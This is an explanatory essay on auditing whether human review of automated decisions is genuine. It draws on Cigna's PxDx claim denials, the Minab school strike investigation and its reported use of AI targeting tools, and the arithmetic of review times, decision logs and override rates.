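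Refusing a claim in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse screened it and a medical director then reviewed it. Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills without question, but PxDx made it cheap to refuse them. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding a test for nerve damage to the list would lead it to refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million.

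A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that refusing 50 claims took "all of 10 seconds". Muney, who spoke on the record and defended the system, said that the claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". He considered it inefficient to have doctors examine each one because Cigna would have to hire many more doctors. Spending five minutes on each of 300,000 refusals would take 25,000 hours, or the full working time of about 78 doctors for two months.

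One of the refused claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna wrote that the test had not been medically necessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though van Terheyden would probably have needed a test to document one. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Few patients get as far as an independent review, and Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent would appeal against a PxDx refusal.

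An auditor can calculate the most time each review could have had without relying on the 1.2-second figure. Every month Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard of the cases they had cleared. According to the one ProPublica saw, Cheryl Dopke, who had signed van Terheyden's letter, denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she had at most 9.5 seconds for each claim. If she worked twelve hours on all 59 days, the limit rises to 21 seconds, which is still too short to open and read a patient's file for every claim.

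### Cigna's reply

Before publication, Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. After publication, it gave four examples of what it considered misleading, which ProPublica listed in a later article. They concerned denial of care, doctors' incentives, who benefited from the savings, and the share of claims that went through PxDx, but not the 1.2-second figure.

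In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) said that the review takes place after treatment, covers about 50 low-cost procedures and does not use artificial intelligence or an algorithm. Refusals through PxDx made up less than 1 per cent of all its claims. On a separate web page, Cigna says that the system automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks, and that medical directors review those where the codes do not match. A doctor whose claim is refused can resubmit it with a corrected code.

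The dispute is about the refused claims, which Cigna says a doctor reviews. The 94 per cent figure may well be accurate, but it covers claims that software paid without a doctor, and patients have no reason to object to those. If the same rate applied in early 2022, the 300,000 refusals were 6 per cent of about five million claims, and software paid the other 4.7 million.

Cigna's better argument is that its doctors had a simple question to answer. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said that medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. A doctor who knows the policy by heart might compare two codes in a few seconds. But the software has already made that comparison, so repeating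 it adds very little. Van Terheyden's case depended on his medical record, which Cigna did not list among the things its doctors look at.

### The lawsuits and state law

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and others brought a similar case in Connecticut that November. The California plaintiffs argued that their health plans promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna answered that medical directors did make the decisions, using PxDx.

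Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading of the plans in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plans' plain language does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The patients also relied on a California law that allows only a licensed physician or a competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The law sets no minimum review time, but Drozd wrote that, on the patients' account, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm".

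At that stage Drozd had to treat the patients' allegations as true, so his order does not establish that the reviews took 1.2 seconds. He also dismissed part of the case. None of the patients had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, and three of the six, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, could not show that PxDx had handled their claims. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three, who had no evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a common difficulty in such lawsuits.

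In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. An auditor can ignore this dispute, since a simple list of codes can replace a doctor's judgment as completely as a neural network can.

The lawsuit has since given the patients' lawyers access to records that journalists could not demand. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and the lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses under oath, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed that the patients ask to represent a wider class on 29 October. The trial was still set for 30 November 2027, so a finding on how long the doctors took may be far off.

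In 2023 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna how many claims each medical director had refused and how often patients won on appeal. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with state law, which requires them to be objective and flexible in each case. In April 2025 the insurance broker NFP reported that several state legislatures were considering bills on the use of AI in coverage decisions. If a law only requires a physician to make the decision, an insurer can argue, as Cigna did, that signing the refusal is enough. Requiring insurers to record what the physician opened, and for how long, would make a breach much easier to prove.

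### Averages, batches and teams

An average review time of 1.2 seconds doesn't rule out careful review of some claims. Suppose Cigna's doctors refused 297,000 of the 300,000 claims at a pace of 50 every ten seconds. That would take 16.5 hours, leaving enough of the 100 hours to spend 100 seconds on each of the other 3,000. A doctor who remembered studying difficult claims would then be telling the truth. But if a proper check takes at least 30 seconds, no more than 4 per cent of the refusals can have had one.

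Batch approval makes the time per case hard to interpret. A doctor might spend an hour studying whether a vitamin D test is ever useful for a certain diagnosis, then refuse 5,000 identical claims with one click. Even counting that hour, the average would be less than a second per claim, although the doctor had thought seriously about the rule. That could be a reasonable way to apply a policy with no exceptions, but the doctor has not reviewed each case and will miss any patient whose file contains a reason to depart from the rule. An auditor should therefore find out whether the cases in a batch were alike and whether the reviewer could take one out.

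If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each spend five minutes on a target, it receives 15 minutes of work, but nobody has studied it for more than five. That may be enough if each of them checks something different, but if all three read the same summary, the extra ten minutes add little. The auditor should calculate the maximum time per target separately for each role and compare it with what that person was supposed to check.

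### When the calculation is conclusive

The calculation can refute a claim of review if even the most generous limit on the time available is shorter than the minimum time the claimed check would take. The auditor needs a definite list of checks, preferably from the institution's own procedure, and a realistic minimum time for them, which a competent person can establish by carrying them out. Dopke's numbers can refute any claim that she read each patient's file. The figures for Gaza's lawyers and for Maven can't refute a claim of review, because the limits are longer and depend on guesses about staffing.

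A high limit on the time available for each review doesn't prove that the review was real, because people may not use the time they have, or may use it badly. B., for example, could apparently have spent longer on each name. In Kabul, the drone team watched a white Corolla for eight hours and still mistook an aid worker for a bomber.

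## Obtaining evidence that an institution withholds: the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not published its findings by early December. Outsiders have had to rely on satellite images, the work of reporters and human rights groups, and leaks from anonymous officials.

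### The strike and the count of the dead

AP (2026) reconstructed the morning from videos, satellite images and interviews. At about 9:40 a.m., staff learned that bombs were falling on Tehran and began phoning parents to come and collect their children. Some families had left by the time the missiles arrived. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, between 170 and 264 pupils were still there, and three missiles hit the compound in quick succession. AP could not verify how many hit the school itself.

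Estimates of the death toll differ, partly because Iran's government controlled most of the evidence. It shut down the internet on the first day and kept most foreign journalists out, and families feared punishment for speaking. A resident told AP that doctors at the local hospital had estimated at least 108 bodies there that evening, and thought this was too low. State media reported about 150 deaths the next day and 168 soon afterwards. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died, according to Reuters (2026). Iranian authorities gave the New York Times a total of at least 175, a figure Human Rights Watch (2026) repeated after matching some names on lists of the dead with labels on body bags and coffins.

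Airwars spent months identifying victims from public sources. It named 157 people, 123 children aged 13 or younger and 34 adults, and estimated that between 157 and 168 people were killed. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths, though it may have worked from the same names. Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media for a figure of 168 children and 14 adults. Airwars named more than twice as many adults, so 168 is more likely to be the total for everyone killed. The Airwars count deserves the most weight because anyone who finds a wrong or missing name can correct it.

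### The outdated listing and the analyst's note

The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been part of that base. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which dates the wall between the school and the base to some time between 2013 and 2016. The school also had a separate entrance, a website and social media accounts. The database that American staff use to develop targets still listed it as a military site.

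The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least one American analyst flagged the change in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. That tool had no link to the official target database, a system from the 1980s that relies heavily on manual entries. Staff reviewed the building several more times without updating its entry. Congress's audit office warned of long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and an automated replacement for the database is years late.

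An officer who read every page of the building's file in February would still have seen it described as a naval facility. More time with the file or a stronger will to refuse would not have helped. The officer would have needed a recent image, an internet search or the 2019 note. Whatever else went wrong, information was the most clearly unmet of the six conditions of real review. A US official similarly told AP that the people who developed the target did not know the building was a school because the analyst's discovery had not spread widely enough.

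The Los Angeles Times also raised the question of whether Central Command requested vetting of the intelligence behind its targets, which a single record could answer. US doctrine lets commanders choose whether to request this vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper it would be unthinkable to skip it for the first day of a campaign. Central Command did review its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it also requested the vetting.

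Another safeguard had weakened before the war. The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of hospitals, schools and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who led a branch of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that staff there knew the list was out of date, and that work to update it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shrank the centre. Bryant's account is good evidence of the list's condition while he worked there, but not of what Central Command consulted in February. According to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), the consequences of the cuts may lead the Pentagon to restore part of the wider programme.

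### Who blamed people and who blamed software

In March, Admiral Cooper stated the official position that humans make the final decisions, and nobody has claimed that software launched the missile by itself. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had also made the final decision at Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Petraeus left the Army in 2011 and offered this as a belief. It is probably correct, but it doesn't explain why the people who approved the target failed to learn that it was a school. Sources have given the press at least three explanations for that failure.

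The earliest reports blamed people. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026), as reprinted in the Oman Observer under the title *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, reported that officials conducting the preliminary inquiry had examined whether AI models or other data-processing software caused the error, and considered new technology an unlikely cause. A week later, Albergotti (2026) went further in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, arguing that human analysts had missed changes in satellite images and failed to record public information about the school, and that AI would probably not have made this mistake.

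Albergotti's sources were former military officials and people familiar with "aspects of the bombing campaign". They could explain how the United States normally builds a list of fixed targets, and much of the article describes what "would have" happened at Minab under normal practice. They did not know whether anyone had requested a comparison of old and new images. Their account is therefore good evidence of normal procedure but much weaker evidence of what happened in this strike. The claim that AI would have caught the error is a guess, because no one tested it.

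*US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) recounts a CNN report of 7 July in which sources blamed a decision by senior commanders. Three people said that senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the Iranian target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of them said that commanders went ahead for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the lists at the start of the war. In a later report, Cohen describes these as warnings in critical databases. Someone who saw the messages could know what they contained, but it is harder to know why a commander ignored them unless the commander explained it in front of the source or in writing. It is also unclear whether a warning was attached to the school's own entry or applied to the list in general.

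On 18 September, Bloomberg published an investigation that, according to Torpey (2026) in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. They listed a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on technology from Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting software. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, adds that the failures included outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site and compressed timelines. EconoTimes reports Bloomberg as saying that Maven recommended the school site as a target. These officials may have read interviews and logs that Albergotti's sources never saw. But they are anonymous, and readers can't tell whether "overreliance" is the investigators' formal finding or one official's summary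 of it.

These accounts are mostly compatible. Albergotti's sources explain how a wrong entry got into the database and stayed there, while Bloomberg's explain why nobody caught it before the strike. An analyst could have failed to update a record in 2019, and a targeting officer could have trusted a screen that displayed the same record in 2026. CNN's account could also be true if commanders approved the old list without checking it and staff below them then assumed that somebody had.

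The accounts differ on how much the military used AI for fixed targets. Albergotti wrote that the military mostly used it to find unknown or moving targets, which is hard to reconcile with Maven recommending a strike on a building that had been on file for years. "Recommended" might mean that Maven identified the building as suspicious, or only that it ranked an existing database entry. In the second case, the original mistake was human, but the software could have made an old entry look like a new finding. The officials who thought in March that technology was an unlikely cause were speaking at the start of the inquiry, so the September account deserves more weight on this point.

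In CNN's account, commanders went ahead despite a warning in a database, apparently because of the schedule. This was not automation bias, because they disregarded the system's warning instead of trusting the system too much, and better training in the limits of AI would not have fixed it. If Bloomberg's sources are also right, the people who bypassed the warnings may not have been the ones who trusted Maven, and the two groups may have had different reasons.

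Each group of sources may also have had something to protect. Maven's supporters benefit if the fault lies with an old database. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the database, benefits if commanders ignored its warnings, and commanders benefit if the software misled them. Their accounts are still evidence, and are more credible where they agree despite these competing interests. They all agree that the listing was out of date. The claim that warnings were bypassed comes from three people who spoke to one news organisation. The claim that Maven played a part in the strike comes from officials who spoke to another, and most needs checking against the investigators' report.

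### An investigation that stayed inside the command

The investigation's progress is better documented than its contents.

- **Within a week of the strike**, the military had completed two stages of damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen.
- **By 11 March**, it had opened a formal investigation that was to include interviews with everyone from planners to those who carried out the strike (OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026)). The Pentagon later said that a general from outside Central Command was in charge.
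- **In April**, the general submitted the findings to Central Command.
- **On 19 May**, Admiral Cooper told Congress that the Pentagon was "coming to an end" of the investigation, as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported.
- **In late June**, Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". President Donald Trump said he had not read it and added, "I don't think it was us."
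- **In early July**, Central Command still had the findings, and nobody had ordered a third stage of damage assessment.
- **On 15 October**, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) gave the same account that day.

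The election has passed with no known release. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than three weeks to admit that its 2021 strike in Kabul had killed civilians.

The third stage of damage assessment would have produced a second body of evidence. The early stages establish whether a weapon hit its target and what it damaged. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant images and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider campaign. Cohen's sources said that skipping this stage was unprecedented for such a prominent strike. They suspected that leaders feared a repeat of the previous year. That year, a DIA assessment undercut Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job.

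A US official gave Cohen another explanation, that the formal investigation replaced the third stage because the case needed an independent body with no connection to the agencies involved in the strike. This is a serious argument, since the DIA had supplied the outdated data and would have been assessing its own work. But it does not explain why Central Command, which had chosen the target, then kept the independent findings for months. The official explained the delay by saying that the failures went back years and needed further study. One of Cohen's sources insisted that both reviews could have run at the same time. An auditor could test that claim by asking whether the military has ordered third-stage assessments of other strikes during a formal investigation.

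How an institution changes its rules after an accident can also be informative. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, although the military had not officially accepted responsibility. Commanders would have had little reason to add checks on the age of intelligence if they thought the old ones had worked. But political pressure can produce the same changes, so they support the leaks without confirming them.

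### Routes to the file

The table compares ways someone might obtain the Minab investigation or its underlying records. Apart from the entry on the UN mission, it covers the United States.

| Route | What it can obtain | Who can block it | Minab so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Testimony, closed briefings and, with a subpoena, secret documents | The majority party, by issuing no subpoena; the government, by refusing to comply | Hearings and letters, but no report |
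| Inspector general | Internal files, logs and interviews with staff | The defence secretary, where operations or intelligence are involved; the president, who can dismiss the inspector | No public findings |
| Courts | Documents and sworn testimony from the other side | Judges, by dismissing the case early; the government, by claiming that evidence is a state secret | Iran says it has gone to courts in five countries |
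| UN mission | Survivors' accounts, images and whatever governments submit | Either government, by refusing entry or answers | A death toll, and a finding of grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime |
| Information request | Existing records, with secret passages removed | The agency, through delay or classification, subject to a judge's review | No known release |
| Protected whistleblower | Knowledge of which records exist, and sometimes the records | Superiors, by limiting who sees the file or by retaliating | Sources chose reporters, who cannot offer the same legal protection |
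| Resident examiner | A continuous view of files and of staff at work | Whoever grants the access, unless a law guarantees it | None known |

Members of Congress have repeatedly asked the Pentagon about the strike. In March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to ask whether it had used Maven to identify the school as a target, days after a similar request from 46 Democratic senators. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported another demand on 13 July. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told AP that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report. The Pentagon does not have to answer such requests, but a committee's majority can issue a subpoena, and Congress can attach conditions to funding. In the defence policy act it passed in December 2025, Congress held back a quarter of Hegseth's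 travel budget until the Pentagon supplied unedited video of strikes on boats that the Pentagon said were carrying drugs. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes Washington after the election as divided, so the president's opponents may soon have more of these powers.

The wording of a request matters too. On 24 July, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator from Virginia, sent Hegseth seven questions. Four are about the report's release and who still has to approve it, and two are about formal procedures for raising and handling concerns. The remaining question is why the school stayed on the target list for years after an analyst had warned about it. Hegseth could reply to all seven in general terms without handing over a single record. A request for a named record is harder to evade, for example:

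- the full history of changes to the building's entry in the target database;
- the 2019 note, with a list of everyone who opened it;
- any message to Central Command in early 2026 about re-vetting Iranian targets;
- any request for vetting that covered the Minab compound, or confirmation that none exists.

Outsiders could not have written this list in March, but anonymous sources have since revealed that the note and the messages exist. Leaks therefore help outsiders make formal requests, even when the leaked information is too thin to support a verdict.

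An inspector general can see more than a senator's staff, but depends on the people under inspection. US law lets the defence secretary block an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, if the secretary considers this necessary for national security. The inspector general must then notify Congress, so there is at least a record of the obstruction. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and Trump dismissed the Pentagon's in January 2025 along with more than a dozen others.

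Courts can compel an unwilling party to produce evidence, as they did in the Cigna lawsuit, but only if the case isn't dismissed first. *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, reported on 22 November that Iran's government had submitted evidence to courts in the US and four European countries. US law excludes claims for damages against the government over harm that occurred abroad, and European courts generally treat the acts of another state's armed forces as immune. If judges dismiss the cases on these grounds, the Pentagon will never have to disclose anything in them. Iran's government is also an awkward plaintiff, since it has restricted access to the site and, according to Amnesty International, exploited the victims' families for propaganda.

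The UN mission could collect evidence about the school and the dead without American help. EconoTimes reports that the mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. But the mission could not make the Pentagon hand over its target file, so it could not reliably determine what information the people who approved the strike had.

Anyone can file a request under the US Freedom of Information Act, and such requests eventually produced the casualty files from Iraq and Syria. Agencies can withhold properly classified material and much of their internal discussion, and sometimes refuse even to confirm that a record exists. Requesters often have to sue. The watchdog group American Oversight (2026) sued in July 2026 for records on the government's use of Palantir's tools. That case arose from concerns about privacy and data collection and is unrelated to Minab, but contracts, manuals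 and training material from such a case can show how a company's software presents information to its users.

US law protects members of the armed forces who report wrongdoing to an inspector general or to Congress. Giving secrets to a journalist is a crime, and Daniel Hale was convicted of it. Even those who report lawfully can disclose only what they have seen. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews and allowed only a handful of officers to read them. This protects the investigation from leaks but also makes each potential whistleblower easy to identify.

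### What suppliers can see

Institutions often buy their software, so a supplier may hold records that its customer refuses to release. Microsoft's experience with the Israeli military shows that such records can be useful, but also that a supplier can easily miss something.

In May 2025, after protests by employees and campaigners, Microsoft said that it had reviewed whether Israel's military had used Microsoft's Azure cloud service or AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and that it had hired an outside firm to establish further facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, read documents, and found no evidence of such use. Microsoft added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers or on other companies' cloud services. The finding therefore covered only the part of the military's computing that Microsoft could observe.

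Three months later, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, had stored huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft ordered another review. In September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the reviewers had found evidence for parts of the story, including the defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then cut off some services to a unit of the ministry. Microsoft said the reviewers had never opened the customer's data and had relied on the company's own accounts, documents and messages.

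The same company had found nothing in the spring. Its reviewers found something in the autumn because the reporters had named a unit, a service and a kind of data, which told them where to look. An auditor who approaches a supplier should be equally specific. Even then, business records can show only how much a customer used a service, not whether an intelligence officer listened to a recording before approving a target.

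Suppliers further from the customer, such as Anthropic, may know less. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude, as part of Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that he did not know how the military used the model in choosing targets. If that is true, Anthropic cannot settle which description is right, and Amodei's statement is evidence for neither. But it is a reason to doubt any assurance about human oversight that rests on a supplier's terms of use, because a supplier cannot enforce those terms without knowing how its product is used.

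Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. In August a federal judge called the department's measures against the company "illegal and baseless" (ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that a divided appeals panel has let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, and that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. The company has reasons both to criticise its former customer and to avoid blame for a child's death, so an auditor would want documents from it as well as statements.

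Palantir is closer to the evidence because it makes Maven, but it also has a product to sell, and TIME reports that the company has begun to stress civilian protection in its pitch. Without revealing any targets, Palantir could still say whether Maven displays the date of the newest image behind an entry, what a warning about old intelligence looks like, and whether a user can dismiss that warning with one click or has to give a reason. The answers would help to distinguish between the accounts given by CNN's and Bloomberg's sources. If the screen showed no date, officers who trusted it had little reason to question the entry, whereas a prominent warning that someone had to dismiss would suggest a deliberate choice.

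### Secrecy and cleared inspectors

Armed forces have sound reasons to keep parts of a strike investigation secret. The file may reveal how sharp a satellite's images are, which Iranian sites the United States has watched, and which it has overlooked. American forces were still striking Iran in July, so this information remained sensitive. Witnesses may also speak more freely if they know their statements will not be published. For this reason, the US Air Force normally conducts two investigations after a serious aircraft accident. Witnesses in the safety investigation can speak in confidence, and a separate board prepares a report for publication.

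These reasons justify removing passages from the Minab report, but they explain little of why nothing has been published. About two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account, like the one-page account the Air Force's inspector general wrote after the Kabul strike. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had withheld the interviews even from other parts of the US military that could have used them to avoid repeating the mistake. Many officers in those parts of the military hold security clearances. And if Hegseth's advisers did tie publication to an election, their motive was political rather than to protect intelligence sources such as satellites.

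One way to reconcile secrecy with scrutiny is to let a trusted outsider see the evidence and publish only the conclusions. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for doing this, called "managed access", which apply to inspections at short notice. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, but the inspectors choose which ones at random. If the state withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation. No state requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so the rules have no record in practice.

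Bank supervision has been tried for much longer. American regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, where they can read internal records and question staff throughout the year. They keep most of what they learn confidential. An examiner in a targeting directorate could likewise watch ordinary work before anything went wrong, whereas everyone who has studied Minab began after the strike. The usual objection is that examiners grow sympathetic to the people they work beside for years. Rotating the examiners helps, as does paying them from a budget the armed forces do not control.

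At Minab, a cleared inspector could answer several questions in public without describing an image or a source:

1. How old was the newest image that anyone opened before approving the target?
2. Did Central Command request the optional vetting?
3. Did a warning apply to this building, and at what rank did someone decide to proceed?
4. Did Maven single out the building, or only pass on an existing entry?

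These answers seem unlikely to help Iran, although officials could argue otherwise. The building no longer exists, and the outdated listing has been in the newspapers since March. A finding about the age of images across the whole target list would be more sensitive, so an inspector might reasonably give it to Congress in private.

The reliability of the inspector's answers would depend on the terms of access. Central Command should not choose which files the inspector sees, and it should be able to remove secrets from the published version but not change the conclusions. The inspector would also need to search beyond the official target database. Someone with access only to that database would have found a complete and consistent entry for a naval facility in Minab and missed the analyst's note, which was in another tool.

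## Reading logs and approval rates

Logs and summary figures are both easy to misread. A regulator, a court's expert or a cleared inspector may be able to obtain the log where an institution's software records each case. Other outsiders may get only a summary, such as the share of recommendations that reviewers changed.

### What a useful log contains

For each case, an auditor needs to know:

- what the machine proposed, and which version of the software produced the proposal;
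- what the screen displayed, and which files or images the reviewer opened;
- when the reviewer opened each item and when they decided;
- who made the decision, and what it was;
- the reason the reviewer gave;
- what happened next, including any reversal by a superior or on appeal.

Logs often don't show whether a reviewer's decision took effect. Jarmak points out that a system can record a reviewer's rejection and still allow the rejected action. At the invented insurer, a nurse might press Change while a nightly program keeps sending refusal letters from the original list. The auditor can check for this by comparing a sample of changed cases with the letters patients received.

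Changed recommendations need a fuller record. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people working with AI agents, would record the original output, the changes, the result, the reviewer, the reason and the time. It would also mark whether the reviewer only reworded a decision or replaced it with a different one. Without that mark, a nurse who corrects the spelling in a refusal letter would count as overriding the software, just like a nurse who grants six more days of care.

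*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, suggests checking decision records for missing fields. It also recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the machine's recommendation. An auditor can then count how often reviewers gave up a correct answer for the machine's wrong one.

The two extracts below are invented. They assume the insurer has improved its software, which now logs each step and prompts the nurse for a reason whenever they confirm or change a recommendation. In both, a hospital requests twenty days of nursing care and the software recommends fourteen.

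Case 4417:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Nurse 12 opens the recommendation |
| 10:02:38 | Nurse 12 opens the physiotherapy notes |
| 10:05:50 | Nurse 12 opens the hospital doctor's letter |
| 10:08:27 | Reason: "Walks 50 m and climbs stairs unaided (physio, 3 March). Daughter at home." |
| 10:08:31 | Nurse 12 presses Confirm |
| 10:08:32 | The insurer sends the letter; the patient does not appeal |

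Case 4431:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:31:02 | Nurse 27 opens the recommendation |
| 14:31:06 | Reason: "Recommendation clinically appropriate." |
| 14:31:07 | Nurse 27 presses Confirm |
| 14:31:08 | The insurer sends the letter |
| 12 days later | The patient appeals; another nurse opens the physiotherapy notes, finds two recent falls and grants 20 days |

The insurer's old software would have stored "reviewed by a clinician" for both cases. Nurse 12 spent more than six minutes on one case, opened the documents relevant to how much care the patient needed, and gave a reason that an auditor can check against the notes. Nurse 27 spent five seconds on the other, opened no medical records, and entered a sentence that would fit any patient. Nurse 27's review would have been a formality even if the patient had recovered within fourteen days.

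A single entry like the second one doesn't prove much, because Nurse 27 might have read the notes earlier in another program. That explanation becomes hard to believe if hundreds of the nurse's entries look the same.

### What an override rate can prove

Institutions that keep their logs private may still disclose an override rate, the share of the machine's recommendations that reviewers reject or change. Some overrides correct the machine's errors, and others replace a correct recommendation with a wrong decision. The rate is therefore the sum of two parts:

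override rate = (machine error rate × detection rate) + (share of correct recommendations × false-rejection rate)

The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct ones that they reject. Good reviewers have a high detection rate and a low false-rejection rate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls this combination appropriate reliance, which means stepping in when the output is wrong and trusting it when it is right.

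Suppose reviewers receive 10,000 recommendations and override 50, or 0.5 per cent. If the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time, 1,000 of the recommendations are wrong. Even if all 50 overrides corrected an error, the reviewers caught only 5 per cent of the errors. If the machine is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, there are ten errors, and the 50 overrides could include all of them.

| Machine error rate | Wrong recommendations in 10,000 | Highest possible detection rate with 50 overrides |
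|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100% |

These figures are upper limits. In every row, all 50 overrides could have been rejections of correct recommendations, so the reviewers might have caught no errors. A low override rate can therefore refute a claim of careful review when the machine often errs, but no override rate can confirm such a claim without other evidence. The officers who used Lavender believed it erred in about 10 per cent of cases, which is often enough for a low rate to count against the claim.

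A high override rate can be just as misleading as a low one. If the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time, perfect reviewers override 10 per cent of its recommendations. Reviewers who reject every tenth recommendation without reading it have the same override rate, but they catch only about a tenth of the errors.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* says more bluntly that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. This rule works only over enough cases. Someone who reviews 500 recommendations from a machine that errs once in 1,000 has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no errors, and would then be right to approve everything. If the error rate were 10 per cent, about 50 of the 500 recommendations would be wrong, and approving them all would mean the review had failed.

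### Judging approved cases afresh

To interpret an override rate, the auditor needs an estimate of the machine's error rate that does not depend on the reviewers. Overrides and successful appeals reveal only the errors that somebody noticed. A supplier's accuracy figure may come from easier cases or an earlier version of the software. The best method is to have experts judge a random sample of approved cases afresh:

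1. Draw the approved cases at random from the whole period, including nights and busy days.
2. Add a sample of overridden cases, so that the experts can also find out how many overrides were right.
3. Remove the machine's recommendation and the reviewer's decision from every file.
4. Have two experts judge each case separately, and ask a third to settle disagreements.
5. Compare the experts' answers with the machine's recommendations.

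Suppose the insurer's nurses approved 9,950 of 10,000 recommendations and changed 50. Experts judge 400 of the approved cases and find the recommendation wrong in 24, or 6 per cent, which suggests about 597 errors among all the approvals. They also judge all 50 overrides and find that 35 corrected an error. The machine therefore made about 632 errors, of which the nurses caught 35, a detection rate of 5.5 per cent. The other 15 overrides replaced correct recommendations, so the false-rejection rate is about 0.16 per cent.

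With a sample of 400, the error rate among approvals could plausibly be from 4 to 9 per cent, which puts the detection rate between about 4 and 8 per cent. Even at the higher detection rate, the nurses missed most of the errors.

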